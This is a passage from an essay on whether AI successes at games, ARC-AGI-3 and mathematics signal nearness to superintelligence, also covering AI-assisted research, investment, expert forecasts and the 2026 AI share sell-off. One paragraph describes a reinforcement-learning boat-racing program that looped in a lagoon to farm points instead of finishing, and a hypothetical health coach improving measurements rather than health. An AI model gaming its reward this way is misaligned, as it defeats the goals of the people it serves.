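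More recent models have the same kind of help. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra completed the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. It worked from network traffic and data files, without seeing the game's graphics. Canaan and colleagues would require the model and a person to have the same view of the game, so by their standards this was not a fair comparison. Starting areas are also meant for beginners. But nobody had trained a network specifically for this task, whereas DeepMind trained one for each Atari game.

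### Games nobody had seen before

Chollet had said that skill at a game known to the developers proves little. In March 2026 ARC Prize, an organization he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

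The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a player finishes and on how few actions the player needs. This makes the benchmark a partial measure of intelligence in Chollet's sense, because actions are a form of experience and a player who needs less experience has learned more efficiently. The benchmark also resembles the test Schaul and colleagues proposed, in which a program faces many games and no single game has much effect on the result.

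R&D World reported that every AI system scored below 1% at the launch. The table combines that result with figures from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
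| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Astra's two scores come from two ways of handling memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the software condenses long histories. At low reasoning effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other, so it probably lost most of its points in the first because it no longer had access to what it had worked out earlier.

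The second set-up is the fairer comparison with people, who do not have to forget their reasoning between moves. Chollet accepted general features that a company offers to all its customers, but ruled out software built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Some of the apparent leap between July and September therefore came from a change in testing. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 would have beaten Claude Opus 5 with better settings. Even so, progress from under 1% to at least 62.7% in six months was very fast.

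With OpenAI's memory features, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. Astra made up an algebraic shorthand for each game and used it to note where objects were, what they did and which moves to make next. It learned new rules within a single game, whereas AlphaGo Zero had needed millions of games to master one set of rules.

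The action count leaves out what a player knew beforehand. Chollet's formula divides skill by priors as well as experience, and Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read. Developers can also build many similar games and train on them, which would raise a system's skill without making it better at learning. ARC Prize did not call the result AGI, and pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Kurenkov saw the same limitation in Go, and ARC-AGI-3 removes only part of it, by hiding the rules from the player.

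### The return of reinforcement learning

Text prediction alone did not produce models that could learn new games like this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. It wrote out a long chain of thought before answering, and OpenAI had improved that thinking through reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe in January 2025 with its model R1:

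1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checks them. It compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs a piece of code on test cases. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. Each answer receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in the others less likely.

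Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. In DeepSeek's purest version of the experiment, the model had seen no worked examples of such reasoning except any in its original training text. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

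DeepMind had improved AlphaGo's policy network in a similar way, by making the winner's moves more likely after each game. But a program in self-play always has an opponent of its own strength, while a reasoning model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, so somebody has to keep supplying problems of the right difficulty. DeepSeek also tried a tree search modelled on AlphaGo's, but gave it up because text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game can, and the company could not train a good enough network to judge unfinished reasoning.

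Reinforcement learning worked here because the language model already made sensible guesses. A network with random weights would write gibberish, so it would never solve a problem or receive a reward. AlphaStar had the same difficulty in StarCraft II, where it needed to learn from human games before self-play was useful. The people who had argued from AlphaGo's method were right that learning from a reward would matter, but it mattered only after pretraining, which they had mostly overlooked.

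### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's search more directly. It wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and treated proving as a one-player game. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is one step of reasoning, and the player wins when nothing is left to prove. A language model suggested moves, a tree search explored them, and training reinforced the steps that led to complete proofs. To get enough practice problems, DeepMind used another model to translate mathematical questions written in ordinary language into millions of formal statements.

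In July 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they earned 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

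A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limits. DeepMind had first come close to gold with a game-like search, but a more general method surpassed it within a year, as had happened to many hand-built parts of game programs.

### The era of experience

In April 2025 David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that AI had lost something when it moved from games to human text, which was the ability to discover knowledge for itself. Their case goes roughly as follows:

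1. A system that imitates people can become competent at many things, but imitation is unlikely to take it far beyond them.
2. In mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used most of the best human data.
3. New theorems and scientific discoveries are not in that data.
4. AI therefore needs a source of data that gets better as the AI does, and its own experience is such a source.
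5. Systems that act over long periods and learn from the results will eventually have far more data of this kind than people have ever written, and will surpass systems that learn from people.

The first step of the argument depends on the words "unlikely" and "far", because a model that has read every field may combine ideas that no single person knows, so it can exceed any individual without any experience of its own. Silver and Sutton are more convincing about the danger of inheriting mistakes. An AI that had learned to reason only from people who lived thousands of years ago might explain the physical world through spirits, and it could correct that mistake by experiment but not by any amount of imitation.

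They also criticized training on people's ratings of a model's answers, the method companies had used to make chatbots helpful, because raters have to guess how well an answer would work. Someone who has eaten a cake, for example, can judge its recipe better than someone who has only read it.

The obvious objection, which critics of AlphaZero had also raised, is that most things in life, such as friendships, laws and novels, have no score to measure their success. Silver and Sutton reply that the world has many measurable signals. An AI health coach could use heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a language tutor could use exam results. The user's feedback would determine which signals to use and correct that choice if it led to bad results.

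This reply works well when a signal is close to what people want, as a Spanish exam is. Otherwise the system may learn to raise the signal without achieving the aim. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly and catching fire, and scored higher than human players without finishing the race. A user could notice that failure, but it is much harder to notice that a health coach has improved a patient's measurements without improving the patient's health. The proposal depends on people correcting a bad signal faster than the system learns to exploit it. Silver was confident enough in the general idea to leave DeepMind and found a company based on it.

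### Checkable and open-ended work in 2026

Later results in mathematics strongly support the part of the argument about checkable work. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had answered 98% of the questions in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

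The VP ≠ VNP proofs concern the determinant and the permanent, two similar formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. The determinant, which can be computed quickly, adds some products of the table's entries and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that both proofs come with versions in Lean.

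A day later OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, the problem on which AlphaTensor had saved a few multiplications. It shows that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations.

None of these proofs was in the human data, but the systems that produced them started from human mathematics, and mathematicians had chosen the questions long before. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is worth proving.

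Programming has advanced in a similar way. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner reported that Claude had translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into another programming language in 11 days while one engineer supervised. Unlike deciding what a new program should do for its users, such a job suits reinforcement-trained models especially well, because a computer can test whether the new program does exactly what the old one did.

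In November 2026 the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its growth suggests that much of the gain from training on checkable problems stays near the kinds of tasks the models practised, since a general ability to reason well should narrow the gap. This limit is less severe than the one on game programs, because mathematics and software matter far more than Go and reasoning models remain useful at much else. The gap may also partly reflect measurement, because improvement is easier to prove on tasks whose answers can be scored.

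The best general models still play chess only at the level of a strong club player, even though chess results can be checked. Checkable results are therefore not enough for a model to master a skill, because someone also has to decide that the skill is worth training.

### The automation of AI research

Arguments that superintelligence is near now seldom depend on a program winning a game. Hassabis still talks about chess, and in a video recommended by ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026), he explains how AI mastered the game and worries that AI could go rogue. But when he said in May 2026 that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, and that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) attributed this to growing confidence that the industry has found the right technical approach. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for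 AGI* lists world models and continual learning, which would let a model keep learning after its training ends, among the things he says are still missing.

The main argument for something faster than that is Good's, applied to AI research instead of machine design. A model that writes code and runs experiments can do part of the work of building its successor, which AlphaGo could not. Evidence about that work therefore bears directly on an intelligence explosion in a way that game results did not.

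In November 2026, OpenAI reported on its agents' success at research tasks assigned by staff that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated that the agents completed 46% of these tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

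Google DeepMind reported in October that it found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organizational investment.

These reports are easier to reconcile than they look, because OpenAI counted tasks and Google DeepMind measured the pace of the whole enterprise. A simple calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose half of the time in a research project goes on people's work and half on waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. If AI takes over a share s of the people's work and does it instantly, the project speeds up by a factor of:

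speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − s))

With s at 46%, the factor is 1.3. With s at 12%, the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that needed no human help, the factor is only 1.06, which would be hard to see in any index. Both figures are rough. AI also saves time on work it shares with people, while OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks of a certain length that somebody thought worth giving to AI.

By the same formula, AI that did all of the people's work would only double the speed of research, because the experiments would take as long as before. Research could go much faster only if AI found ways to learn more from each experiment or to need fewer chips, and the dispute over an explosion is now about whether it can. Better algorithms have reduced the need for chips before, as in AlphaGo Zero. But choosing which experiments to run is among the more open-ended parts of research, where Kapoor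 and his co-authors see AI lagging.

Google DeepMind's position may be changing. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief technologist, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who worked on the 2013 Atari player, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains. This is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the effect is very recent or he was counting contributions that had not yet changed the trend. If the effect is large, the company's capability index should soon rise faster.

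## 2014 to 2026: hype, money and expectations

Few people now argue from a game result alone that superintelligence is near, but game results have helped companies raise a lot of money. Investors and governments do not need proof that AGI is close before they spend, because a small chance of an enormous return, or the fear that a rival will get there first, may be enough.

### Google buys DeepMind

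In January 2014, about a month after DeepMind released its Atari paper, Google agreed to buy the company. Google did not disclose the price, but *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400–500 million. MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014) treated this as the price of about a dozen deep-learning researchers, or more than $30 million each. The technology site Re/code, quoted in Payne's *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (2014), also called the deal largely a way to acquire talent and reported that Google's chief executive, Larry Page, had led it himself.

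The Atari program clearly impressed Page, whose company had bought DeepMind. At the TED conference that March, he showed a video of it and made the argument from method, stressing that the same program had learned all the games and asking the audience to imagine that kind of intelligence managing their schedules. His enthusiasm for the program fits with the reports about talent, because the Atari paper was the best public evidence of what DeepMind's researchers could do.

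Google had owned DeepMind for two years when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and had paid for the staff and hardware that explain much of AlphaGo's lead over other Go programs. The purchase also led rivals to spend. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, a month before DeepMind announced AlphaGo, partly because they did not want Google to develop AGI first.

### AlphaGo and China's AI plan

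On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to a New York Times report relayed by Quartz, two unnamed professors who had advised the government said AlphaGo's victories had played a role in the plan. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, calls AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* and points out that the plan appeared less than two months after Ke Jie's last loss to the program.

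The order of events makes it very unlikely that Ke's defeat prompted the plan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI among 11 priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese government bodies issue a three-year plan for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes a strategy for AI research |
| March 2017 | China's science minister says that officials are drafting a national AI plan |
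| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the plan |

Officials were already drafting the national plan two months before Ke played. The match against Lee Sedol could have had more influence, since it came before both that drafting and the three-year plan. But the State Council had made AI a priority eight months before that match, so AlphaGo at most made an existing policy more urgent or more ambitious, which is all the two professors claimed.

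*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explained the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. Rogier Creemers placed the plan in a long tradition of central planning that relies on technology to raise productivity and improve government. He compared the plan to a letter to Santa, with many wishes and little idea of how to fulfil them except by spending money. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought it also served China's science ministry, which was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. Even if these explanations are right, AlphaGo could still have helped officials win an argument they were already having.

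Kai-Fu Lee also credits the plan with a surge in private money. Chinese startups received 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, passing American startups for the first time. But the plan came out more than halfway through that year, and New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets.

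### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is the clearest case of investors paying for an argument based on games. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, more than twice what Google reportedly paid for DeepMind, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Cooley, a law firm that advised the company, calls this Europe's largest seed round (a startup's first major investment) in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Ineffable had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*.

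Ineffable plans to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, without pretraining on human data. This plan goes further than *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in which Silver and Sutton argued that experience would come to matter more than human data. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the investment, and both published their reasons for investing.

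Sequoia's case, by Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, goes roughly like this:

1. Go is the ultimate test of machine intelligence, because it has too many positions for a computer to solve by brute force.
2. Removing human data and relying only on self-play raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000.
3. Systems trained on human data may have fundamental limits.
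4. A system that learns only from experience could rediscover language, science and mathematics, and then go beyond them.

The second step leaves out AlphaGo Master, which used human data and was rated only 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero. Most of the gain that Huang and Lin credit to removing human data therefore came from other changes, such as better network design.

Lightspeed's *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026) presents Silver's career as a steady removal of human knowledge, from the Atari player through AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero to AlphaProof. The pattern holds as far as MuZero, but AlphaProof began with a language model and practised on problems that people had written. AlphaStar, which is on Sequoia's list of Silver's successes, also needed human games. His teams returned to human data for problems that a program could hardly ever solve by random trial, and most of what Ineffable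 hopes to discover is of that kind.

Ineffable may find a way around this, perhaps by designing simulated worlds that start easy and get harder. Its recent hires suit the task. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that three of the six had worked on AlphaStar, and that one of those, Junhyuk Oh, was among the first to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. The company has also arranged for computing power from Google, Silver's former employer (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

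The size of the investment is weak evidence of how likely Ineffable is to succeed. Huang and Lin themselves call the bet "genuinely contrarian" and the timeline uncertain. If an investor thinks success would make the company worth $1 trillion and failure would make it worth nothing, a 0.5% chance of success is enough to justify a valuation of $5.1 billion, or somewhat more after allowing for the wait and for dilution by later investors. Such an investor could still reasonably have invested while putting the chance of failure at 98%.

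### What researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers are a rough test of whether game victories changed expert opinion. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

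AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives combined median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The most-cited researchers were nearly as optimistic as the people who attended AGI conferences, giving the same 10% and 50% dates and a 90% date ten years later. Only 31% of the people contacted responded, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that respondents expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of human-level machines.

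Katja Grace and her colleagues ran a larger survey in 2016, after AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, and published it as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked a similar question in late 2019 and published the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Grace and her colleagues repeated their question in 2022 and 2023.

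| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | Almost every economically relevant task, better than a typical paid worker | 2060 |
| Summer 2022 | As in 2016 | 2060 |
| Autumn 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 |

The date moved by only a year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and GPT-3. It then moved earlier by 13 years in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey covered authors from more conferences, which might account for some of the change, but it used the same wording.

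No survey used the 2016 wording before AlphaGo beat Lee, so nobody can directly measure the match's effect on forecasts, but there is no sign that it shortened them. For the question most like those in earlier surveys, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a median of 2057, while earlier surveys had given dates from 2035 to 2050. The later date is partly due to the more demanding definition. Researchers had noticed that the field was speeding up, since 67% said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 10% said the first. As a group, they seem to have treated AlphaGo as almost no evidence for changing their forecasts and ChatGPT as much stronger evidence.

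These dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023 the date by which machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For respondents who were asked about every occupation instead, it was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Both dates were earlier than in 2022, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date.

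Sceptics used the 2016 survey too. Winikoff (2017), an information scientist at the University of Otago, cited its estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machines within 45 years to argue that general AI was a long way off, and that winning at chess, Go or *Jeopardy!* was a specialized skill. He was right about the games, but he left out that the same respondents saw a 10% chance of human-level machines within nine years. He also concluded that experts generally do not believe in superintelligence, although the median respondent saw a 50% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of reaching human level.

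The 2016 survey also asked about specific milestones, and the predicted dates for many of them have now passed. The dates below are the years by which researchers thought there was a 50% chance of success.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | People were still beating programs in the annual contest in 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | Pluribus, by the makers of Libratus, beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
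| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, but it did not use video or show that it could beat the best |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | About 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 standard games in 2020 |
| Play a random new computer game as well as a novice, after ten minutes' play | 2028 | Models solved the unfamiliar but fairly simple games of ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 |
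| Beat the best Go players after playing no more games than they have | About 2034 | No program has done it |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | A DeepSeek model beat the top human score on the 2024 problems in 2025 |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2059 | AI proved such theorems in 2026, though people mostly chose them |

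Researchers predicted AI's progress in games fairly well. Angry Birds took longer than they expected, poker took about as long as they expected, and Atari took five years less. Their predictions about mathematics were much worse. They were wrong by about 25 years on the Putnam competition and may be wrong by more than 30 on research. In 2016 they had a long record of progress in games to extrapolate from, but almost none in advanced mathematics. They had no such record for human-level AI either, so those forecasts deserve less weight than the ones about games.

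### Does hype steer research?

In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main research association, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Of those who answered its questions on hype, 79% disagreed that public perception of AI's abilities matched reality, and 74% agreed that hype was driving the direction of research. Another 12% said theoretical research was suffering as a result.

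These answers are useful because researchers know why they and their colleagues choose their topics. But the survey question was how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumed that it was. The statement about perception also did not specify whether the public overestimated or underestimated AI. In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Nobody has shown that they were wrong, though the results in mathematics since then are probably better than many of them expected.

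Attention can also steer research without any false claims, as chess tournaments did when they drew programmers towards fast search.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt looked for exaggeration inside technical papers. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), they described four habits:

- presenting speculation as if it were explanation
- failing to identify what caused an improvement, for example by crediting a new network design when the gain came from careful tuning
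- using mathematics to impress readers instead of making an argument clearer
- choosing words that suggest more than the results support

In "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt blamed flaws in machine learning papers on the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for attracting attention and starting companies. One example was a program said to classify skin cancer at the level of a dermatologist. The program had matched doctors only at labelling a fixed kind of image, while dermatologists have to deal with varied and unpredictable cases.

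Two of these habits are directly relevant to game-playing AI. DeepMind called its 2015 paper on the Atari player *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, although the program needed hundreds of hours to learn games that people pick up in minutes. The AlphaGo Zero paper explains the causes of improvement better, though Sequoia's case for Ineffable overlooks the paper's findings.

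### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise a superintelligent paradise and people who warn of extinction both help companies sell AI, by presenting the products as early versions of something immensely powerful. They say this impresses investors and customers, and draws attention away from present harms such as surveillance, poor working conditions and the use of people's work without permission.

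Ineffable is some evidence for the first part of this charge. Its stated mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence", a phrase that appears in both Sequoia's announcement and the law firm's. Media coverage of such claims is only sometimes credulous. In 2025, Demis Hassabis said that there was a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years and that people would begin to colonize the galaxy in 2030. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, treated the two claims together as hype. They should be judged separately, because the AGI forecast was earlier than most researchers' but within the range of their answers, while the date for colonizing the galaxy had almost nothing to support it.

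The historian of technology Lee Vinsel pointed out in 2021 that critics can spread hype too. He coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about what its technology can do but calls the result frightening instead of wonderful. One of his examples was criticism of social media that accepted the companies' boasts about how well they could influence behaviour. He thought academics had an incentive to do this because dramatic dangers attract grants and readers. Charles Krauthammer's *Be Afraid* fits the description, because it made larger claims for Deep Blue than IBM's own engineers did.

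Vinsel's point applies only to warnings from critics who have not checked the claim about the technology, so it gives no reason to dismiss a warning based on evidence the critic has examined independently.

Many of those who warn about superintelligence also have little to gain from doing so. Good published his argument in 1965, decades before anyone could use it to sell a product. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later dropped the condition.) Such sacrifices are good evidence that people believe what they say, but not that they are right.

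A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. If a company would announce that superintelligence is near whether or not this is true, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a listener should ignore it and look at other evidence. Bender and Hanna's argument supports ignoring what sellers say, but it is also a mistake to treat the announcement as evidence that superintelligence is far away.

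Critics of hype have also underestimated progress. In a 2020 paper on language models and meaning, Bender and Alexander Koller reported that OpenAI's GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals". They argued that this kind of problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-3 could do such sums the same year, so that prediction was wrong. Their main argument was about whether such a model understands anything, which its ability to do sums does not settle.

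Accusations of hype, however, have a mixed record. People who doubted IBM's promises for Watson in medicine were right. Both an accusation of hype and the claim it targets are therefore about as credible as the specific reasons behind them.

### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

By 2026, daily share prices reflected expectations about AI. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that the index fell 5.5% to 24,315 on 5 November, almost 12% below that record. Shares in chip companies fell further. *史诗级暴跌之后，美国AI要算账了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put the day's losses at 9.3% for Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and 17.3% for its rival AMD.

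Investors had three main fears, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). First, the Democrats' recent win in the midterm elections might lead to limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the capacity due to open in the US in 2028. Second, higher interest rates had made borrowing harder for smaller companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Third, investors doubted that AI would earn enough to repay what companies were spending on it.

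Shares fell again later in the month. In the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, the largest ever, the Nasdaq lost 10%, its worst week since 2020, according to Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. The index fell even though Nvidia reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a personal scandal, but the board reinstated him the following Monday, and the shares soared.

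In its review that November, the European Central Bank was worried about debt. It compared the boom to the dotcom and subprime bubbles and counted more than $4 trillion in AI commitments that do not appear on big technology companies' balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that "circular financing" makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. Nvidia, for example, has invested in companies that buy its chips, so some of its sales depend on its own money.

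On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.4%, to 24,187. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia was also expected to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) mentions weak jobs figures. But the index had recovered most of its mid-November losses, and ended the day only about 0.5% below its 5 November close.

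Most of these fears were not about what AI can do. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, how long they must wait for them, and the return they could get elsewhere. Suppose a company will earn $100 ten years from now. At an interest rate of 4%, that is worth about $68 today (100/1.04^10). At 5%, it is worth about $61, so the price falls by 9% even though nobody has changed their mind about the company or its technology.

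Profits may also go to someone other than the companies investors own shares in. In the late 1990s telephone companies borrowed heavily to build networks, and many went bankrupt before they could benefit. As Croucher points out, demand eventually caught up and people used the networks. AI could similarly transform the economy while ruining some of the companies that paid for the data centres. More efficient models could also hurt chip makers by reducing the computing each task needs.

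OpenAI's revenue is more informative than the share prices because it shows what customers will pay for. According to the reports Xinhua cites, sales stalled after a muted response to GPT-6.2, which had just scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can therefore become more capable without becoming much easier to sell, at least within a few weeks. Customers may have little use for the new abilities, they may not have learned to use them yet, or a competitor may sell something as good for less. Only the first explanation would count against the technology, and even then it would be evidence of limited usefulness to current customers more than of distance from AGI.

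By the same reasoning, the earlier rise in prices was no better as evidence that superintelligence was near. A long fall could still slow progress in AI, even if the methods themselves had not reached any limit, because training the largest models is expensive and lenders might stop paying for it. Croucher warns that the damage would be much greater if losses on shares turned into defaults on debt.
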